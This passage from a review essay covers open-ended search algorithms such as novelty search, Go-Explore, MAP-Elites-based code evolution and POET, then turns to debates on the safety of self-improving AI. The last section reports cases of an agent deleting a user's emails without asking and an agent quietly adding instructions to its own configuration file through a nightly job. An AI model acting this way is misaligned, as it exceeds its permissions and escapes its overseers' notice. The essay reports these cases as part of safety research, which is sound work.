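| Task | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, no trap | 8,098.5 | 6,010.5 | 6,756.9 | 7,923.1 |
| Humanoid, with trap | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| Frostbite | 367.4 | 250.0 | 2,978.6 | 3,785.4 |
| Seaquest | 960.0 | 1,044.5 | 2,329.7 | 960.0 |
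| Zaxxon | 9,885.0 | 1,761.9 | 6,723.3 | 7,303.3 |

The two humanoid tasks use different reward scales. Novelty alone got past the trap, but the mixtures did much better. NS-ES beat ES on only two of the twelve Atari games, while NSRA-ES beat it on eight. NSR-ES beat ES on all five games where ES had got stuck, but did worse than ES on most of the others. NSRA-ES failed on Seaquest because it adjusted $w$ too slowly, and checking every 10 generations instead of every 50 fixed this.

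These results favour keeping the reward and adding novelty when progress stops, although all four methods scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. But they don't show how much of the improvement came from novelty, because the new variants also trained three or five networks at once, while ES trained one. Conti and colleagues left separating the two effects for later work.

### Go-Explore

Montezuma's Revenge is difficult because a player must make a long series of correct moves to earn any points. In Pitfall, rewards are even rarer and many moves lose points, so most algorithms learn to stand still. In *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Stanley and Clune (2018) announced a method for such games, which they had developed with Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and Lehman.

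They thought that existing algorithms forgot promising places. An agent rewarded for visiting new places might explore half of one maze, wander into another and lose the way back. By then the path to the unexplored half is no longer new, so the agent gets no reward for returning. Go-Explore instead keeps an archive of game states:

1. Choose a state from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
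2. Return to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there with random moves.
4. Group similar states into cells. Save any state that reaches a new cell, and replace a saved one if the new route scores higher or is shorter.
5. Once the search has found good routes, train a neural network to imitate them under less predictable conditions.

The fourth step is close to MAP-Elites, but its cells represent places in the game instead of kinds of player. In the basic version, a cell was a shrunken, coarse copy of the screen. Another version defined cells using knowledge of the game, such as the room number, the character's position and the keys it held. In both versions, the final network took only the screen as input.

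| Version | Montezuma, screen only | Montezuma, game knowledge | Pitfall, screen only | Pitfall, game knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best in 2018 | 11,347 | – | 0 | – |
| Go-Explore, November 2018 | 35,410 | 469,209 | no reward found | over 21,000 |
| Retrained, December 2018 | 33,836 | 281,264 | – | 20,527 |
| 2020, reloading saved states | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 6,954 | 102,571 |
| 2020, returning by policy | – | 97,728 | – | 20,093 |

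The 2020 figures come from *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of the article published in *Nature* in 2021. The human world record for Montezuma's Revenge was about 1.2 million points.

### The dispute over resets and cells

The first version returned to a state by loading a saved game. Stanley and Clune found that this solved the first level 45 times faster than replaying the moves. This version also relied on a game in which the same moves always have the same result, and many readers questioned whether its scores were comparable with those of algorithms that had to cope with randomness while learning.

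Stanley and Clune replied a week later that the final agent must handle randomness, but the search that trains it often doesn't have to. Robots usually learn in simulators, which researchers can reset and make predictable. Stanley and Clune accepted that learning directly in the real world is a different problem and proposed separate benchmarks for the two. They conceded that they had not tested Go-Explore with randomness during training, where a rival method, Random Network Distillation, held the record.

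Another problem was how much randomness the final test included. Stanley and Clune had used the older convention of making the agent wait for a random number of moves at the start. A stricter convention, called sticky actions, randomly repeats the agent's last move throughout the game. When agents that used game knowledge were tested this way without retraining, their average score on Montezuma's Revenge fell from 469,209 to 72,543. The original agents were therefore weak against this kind of randomness, but training with sticky actions raised the average to 281,264.

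The choice of cells was also open to criticism. A coarse image of the screen works well in Montezuma's Revenge because the character's position is most of what changes, which wouldn't be true of many three-dimensional games. Even in Pitfall, the basic version reached 22 rooms but found no reward. Stanley and Clune suspected that it was treating different rooms that look identical as the same room.

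Ecoffet and colleagues addressed these objections in the later version. The program now chose how coarse to make the image by testing settings on recent frames and preferring those that spread the frames evenly over a suitable number of cells. They trained and tested the final agents with sticky actions. They also built a version that didn't load saved games, in which a neural network learned to travel back to a chosen cell by following the best route found so far.

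The policy version beat earlier algorithms on both games, so Go-Explore doesn't depend on resets. But that version's reported scores use cells built from game knowledge, and the screen-only scores come from the version that reloads saved games. Ecoffet and colleagues answered each objection separately but didn't show that the method works without both game knowledge and resets.

### Archive, novelty or objective

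The best evidence for the archive comes from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only when it succeeded. Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore with an algorithm that earned a bonus for reaching rarely visited cells, using the same cells for both. The bonus-based algorithm never placed the object and found only a fraction of the cells, despite 50 times as much training. Both methods sought new cells, so remembering and returning to them probably made the difference. However, Go-Explore could return to a cell perfectly by reloading the simulator, so this test doesn't separate the benefit of the archive from that of perfect returns.

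Performance also depended heavily on how cells were defined. In the 2020 results, adding game knowledge raised the score about fortyfold on Montezuma's Revenge and about fifteenfold on Pitfall. Some of the gain on Montezuma's Revenge came from also using that knowledge to choose which cells to revisit. As with novelty search in mazes, much of the success depended on researchers identifying which differences mattered.

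Go-Explore still used the objective to choose which route to keep for each cell and to guide the final training, which raised the screen-only score on Montezuma's Revenge from 24,758 to 43,791. This suggests that a search can safely use the score as long as it doesn't discard promising places for scoring low, so Go-Explore isn't evidence for abandoning objectives.

Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged that Agent57, a reinforcement learning system published at about the same time, had also passed human performance on every Atari game, though it used a completely different method from their archive of game states and was tested under easier conditions.

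### Programs in the grid

In 2025 and 2026, researchers put MAP-Elites to a new use in systems where a language model rewrites computer programs and an automatic test scores them. The most widely known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. According to *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025), researchers applied it to 67 mathematical problems, and in many cases it matched or improved on the best known result.

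It is unclear how much AlphaEvolve relies on MAP-Elites. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's developers name MAP-Elites as an inspiration for their program database, along with methods that evolve several separate populations, but give no further details. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, explicitly combines both approaches. Each population, or island, has its own grid, and good programs occasionally move between islands.

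*RankEvolve* (2026) uses the same arrangement to develop search-engine algorithms. Its grid sorts programs by code length and by how much their text differs from the rest of the population. A long program can therefore survive without beating the best short one, just as a tall creature could among Lehman and Stanley's quadrupeds.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) directly tested whether the grid helps by comparing two forms of MAP-Elites with a simple population that admitted a new program only if it beat the worst member. The system surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only with MAP-Elites, and the better form used regions around a fixed set of points instead of a regular grid. This is good evidence that diversity still helps when a language model makes the mutations, although it comes from one system and a small set of problems.

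Systems use the grid in different ways. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* describes a setup that picks the program to rewrite at random from the grid, much as Mouret and Clune did. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) describes OpenEvolve as using the grid only to supply extra programs for the language model to read as inspiration, not to choose which program it rewrites. Such a system can keep a diverse archive and still mostly try to improve the programs that already score well.

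## Algorithms that invent their own problems, and whether they can be controlled

Novelty search and quality diversity eventually stop finding anything new because the problem they work on never changes, so Stanley, Lehman and Soros wanted algorithms that would also produce new problems. Jonathan Brant and Stanley built an early algorithm of this kind, minimal criterion coevolution (MCC), in 2017.

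MCC evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that steer robots through them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. Neither gains anything by doing better. Over a single run, the mazes grew more complicated and the networks continued to solve them. MCC achieved this without the archive or behaviour characterisation that novelty search needs. Stanley and colleagues speculated that after a billion years there might be mazes the size of the solar system and robots able to solve them, but they were unsure whether this would count as open-endedness in the most ambitious sense.

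Minimal criterion coevolution (MCC) does not push a network to improve on a maze it already solves. It also keeps a new maze only if some existing network can solve it immediately, so it discards mazes that a network could have learned to solve with a little training.

### How POET works

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) fixed both problems by giving each new challenge its own agent and time to train. The challenges are obstacle courses of stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground for a simulated two-legged walker. A short list of numbers, such as the range of stump heights, describes each course. A neural network controls the walker, which earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or wasting effort, and loses 100 for falling. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

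POET begins with flat ground and an untrained network, and then repeats these steps, some of them only at intervals:

1. Choose courses whose agents score at least 200, and mutate them to make new courses.
2. Test each new course with the agent it inherits. Discard the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
3. Of the courses that remain, prefer the ones that differ most from earlier courses.
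4. Train every agent on its own course with evolution strategies (ES).
5. Try each agent on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, replace the resident with a copy of the visitor.
6. Retire the oldest courses when there are too many. The limit was 20 in the main experiment.

(The description of the experiment differs slightly on step 3: when too many courses passed the test, POET admitted the ones with the lowest scores first.)

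Suppose an agent scores 280 on flat ground, high enough for POET to let that course reproduce. One mutated copy of the course adds low stumps, and the agent scores 120 on it. Another adds wide gaps, and the agent scores −60. POET keeps the course with stumps and discards the one with gaps. Once the agent has trained to a score of 200 on the stumps, that course may reproduce too. MCC would have rejected both copies because the agent couldn't solve either at first.

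Every agent in POET still maximises an objective, its score on its own course, but the collection of courses has no fixed objective. Transfers let an agent benefit from objectives it wasn't trained on.

In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a new course from the flat one by adding small stumps. The new course's agent inherited the crouch and kept stumbling, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied this agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching agent and improved until it scored 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the crouching agent for 3,000 iterations without transfers, it scored 309 and never learned to stand. A curriculum that only moves from easy tasks to hard ones would have missed this improvement, because it came from training on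 the harder course.

### The tests of POET

Wang and colleagues first tested whether ES could solve POET's courses without POET. They picked a course with wide gaps, one with rugged ground and one with high stumps, and ran ES from scratch five times on each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because a fall loses 100 points and standing still loses almost none. Optimizing the score had led them away from the goal, much as it did in the mazes with dead ends.

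In a stronger test, ES trained on a curriculum. The agent started on flat ground and moved to a slightly harder course each time it scored 200, until it reached the target or used up its budget. Wang and colleagues graded the targets by how many of three conditions they met: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6.0 and roughness of at least 4.5, all well above the values in the standard version of the task. Meeting one condition made a course "challenging", two made it "very challenging" and three "extremely challenging". ES made five attempts at each of 18 targets with the curriculum, and it often reached the challenging courses but fell short on the harder ones.

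Finally, they ran POET three times without transfers. These runs solved no extremely challenging courses, whereas all three normal runs solved some. This is the best evidence in the paper that transfers matter, because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same.

The number of transfers is less convincing. Each normal run included almost 19,000 attempts to replace an agent, and about half succeeded. But the same group later found that the rule allowed false positives, because scores vary by chance and an incoming agent needed only one lucky result to displace a better one.

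### Enhanced POET

The first POET could only combine a few kinds of obstacle, so it would eventually run out of new courses too. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of numbers that described each course with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Picbreeder uses the same kind of network to draw images. NEAT evolves the network, so courses start out simple and can become more detailed over time.

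This created a difficulty for step 3. The original program measured how different two courses were by comparing their stump heights, gap widths and roughness, and a freely drawn landscape has no such list. The new measure compares how courses rank the agents:

1. Run every current and archived agent on the course.
2. Limit very low and very high scores, since they only show that an agent has failed completely or has nothing left to learn.
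3. Replace the scores with ranks, spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. Measure the distance between two courses' lists of ranks. A course's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours.

Suppose there are three agents, with these scores and ranks:

| Agent | Flat ground | Gentle slope | Stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinter | 290 (0.5) | 270 (0.5) | 90 (0) |
| Shuffler | 240 (0) | 200 (0) | 60 (−0.5) |
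| High-stepper | 180 (−0.5) | 160 (−0.5) | 210 (0.5) |

The agents rank in the same order on the slope as on flat ground, so the distance between those two courses is 0, however different they look. The distance from flat ground to the stumps is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.22, because the gait that ranks worst on flat ground ranks best on the stumps.

The researcher no longer has to specify which features of a course matter, a requirement that was a persistent weakness of novelty search. But on the original obstacles, the new measure needed about 82% more computation than the hand-designed one to produce the same range of courses. A stricter transfer rule offset some of this increase by requiring an agent from another course to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both on arrival and after a step of training. In a separate test, this rule cut computation by about a fifth.

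Wang and colleagues also measured whether a run was still producing new challenges. They counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for every agent the run had produced so far, and that some agent later solved. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000. They attributed the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to learn, and expected that even this version would eventually run out of new courses that the walker could physically cross.

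The count measures whether courses are new to the agents, which isn't quite the same as whether they are interesting. POET's agents tend to specialise in their own courses, so they might all fail on a rearrangement of familiar bumps, which would then count as new once one of them had trained on it. Mark Bedau's measurements had a similar weakness, as the artificial world Geb had shown.

### Whether the self-made curriculum was necessary

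In the 2020 paper, Wang and colleagues claim that there seems to be "no other viable method" for learning such skills from scratch. To test this, they took an early, a middle and a late course from each of five runs, always choosing the one with the lowest starting score. They then tried ES and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, both directly and with a curriculum that raised the landscape from flat to full height in steps of 2%. These methods could solve early courses but did much worse than POET on the middle ones and solved none of the late ones.

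Every target was a course POET had already solved, so POET couldn't lose the comparison. Woolley and Stanley's attempt to re-evolve the Picbreeder skull had the same design. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that an algorithm without a target is hard to compare with one that has a target, and that POET can't guarantee reaching any particular course. A fairer test would pick the courses in advance and count how many each method solves. A plain curriculum might well be able to solve some courses that POET would never come across.

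The training budget also favoured POET. In the 2019 test, the curriculum received as many training steps as POET had used on the target's line of ancestors. But POET was training up to 20 agents at once, and there was no way to know beforehand which line would succeed. Solving just one course with POET would therefore require the whole run, which took about ten days on 256 processor cores. POET is more efficient when the goal is to solve many different courses, because they all share the same run.

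The rival curricula were also fairly simple. They trained a single agent on a course that only got harder, with no chance to learn something elsewhere and come back. Comparing against them is a reasonable test of whether having many paths helps, but a more sophisticated curriculum might have succeeded where they failed. Both papers used the same two-dimensional walker, so it's unclear how far even the finding about transfers extends.

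ACCEL, which Jack Parker-Holder, Minqi Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, is one such teacher. Like POET, it mutates existing levels, but it trains a single agent on all of them, so it can't transfer solutions between agents as POET does. It keeps the levels where it estimates that the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. ACCEL worked well enough on mazes and a two-legged walker to suggest that POET's population of specialists is one option among several. The broader idea that a program can usefully invent its own training problems still holds, since ACCEL does that too.

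More recent systems often use a language model to choose the next problem. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in virtual worlds that set their own curriculum and build a library of skills. Language models have learned a lot about what people find worthwhile, which neither version of POET could measure. But the AI agents on the rebuilt Picbreeder kept publishing pictures of foxes, which suggests that their taste is narrower than that of a crowd of people.

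### Recursive Superintelligence

Clune's company, Recursive Superintelligence, is the most expensive attempt so far to apply these ideas to AI research. It launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million and fewer than 30 staff, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). The company said the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. In July it agreed to spend $410 million on computing from Amazon Web Services.

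In June, the system's first results set new records on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up code for graphics processors. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026) adds that the system beat a leaderboard record that people had spent two years improving.

These results are impressive, but the system didn't invent its own problems. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) says it comes up with ideas and experiments "for a target objective", and each benchmark supplies a fixed score to improve. In that respect it's closer to AlphaEvolve than to POET. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel (2026) that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

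### The dispute over safety

In 2017 Stanley and colleagues hoped that open-endedness might make AI safer. Human values are hard to write as a mathematical objective, but evolution has produced them once. It might therefore be easier to find conditions that encourage good values, such as an artificial world where gentle cooperation thrives.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman were more cautious three years later. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* they distinguish what the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. For example, evolution rewarded reproduction, yet people use birth control. The three think much of what is worthwhile in human life depends on such gaps between what is rewarded and what is pursued, so they don't simply want to close them. But the gaps also make the agents hard to control. Breeders did tame foxes in 30 generations,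 but the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were brought in for. The three suggested starting with harmless experiments, such as copying a run partway through to see how far the copies diverge, or asking novelty search for as many behaviours as possible without ever trying one in which the agent hits a wall.

In a debate transcribed in *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates*, Stanley describes open-endedness as choosing what would be interesting, without a destination in mind. The reviewer wasn't convinced that this differs from having another kind of objective. If Stanley is right, though, it's hard to check an open-ended system by comparing its behaviour with its goal.

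Sheth and colleagues argue that safety tests also go out of date, because a system that keeps producing new things will eventually produce something unlike anything the testers saw. In one of their examples, an AI agent deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. This example has little to do with open-endedness, because the agent had an ordinary task and its memory failed. In a more relevant example, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues want safety work to come before large-scale deployment.

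In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune takes the dangers seriously but expects the benefits to outweigh them. He also thinks somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should be involved. He argues that open-ended methods can find weaknesses in AI models, citing Automated Capability Discovery (2025), in which one model invents tasks to test what another can do.

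Finding weaknesses is useful whoever builds the technology. The argument that it will be built anyway is weaker, since another well-funded company may also make its rivals hurry. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) treats starting recursive self-improvement as a choice that depends on what another party does, and argues that there isn't yet a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.
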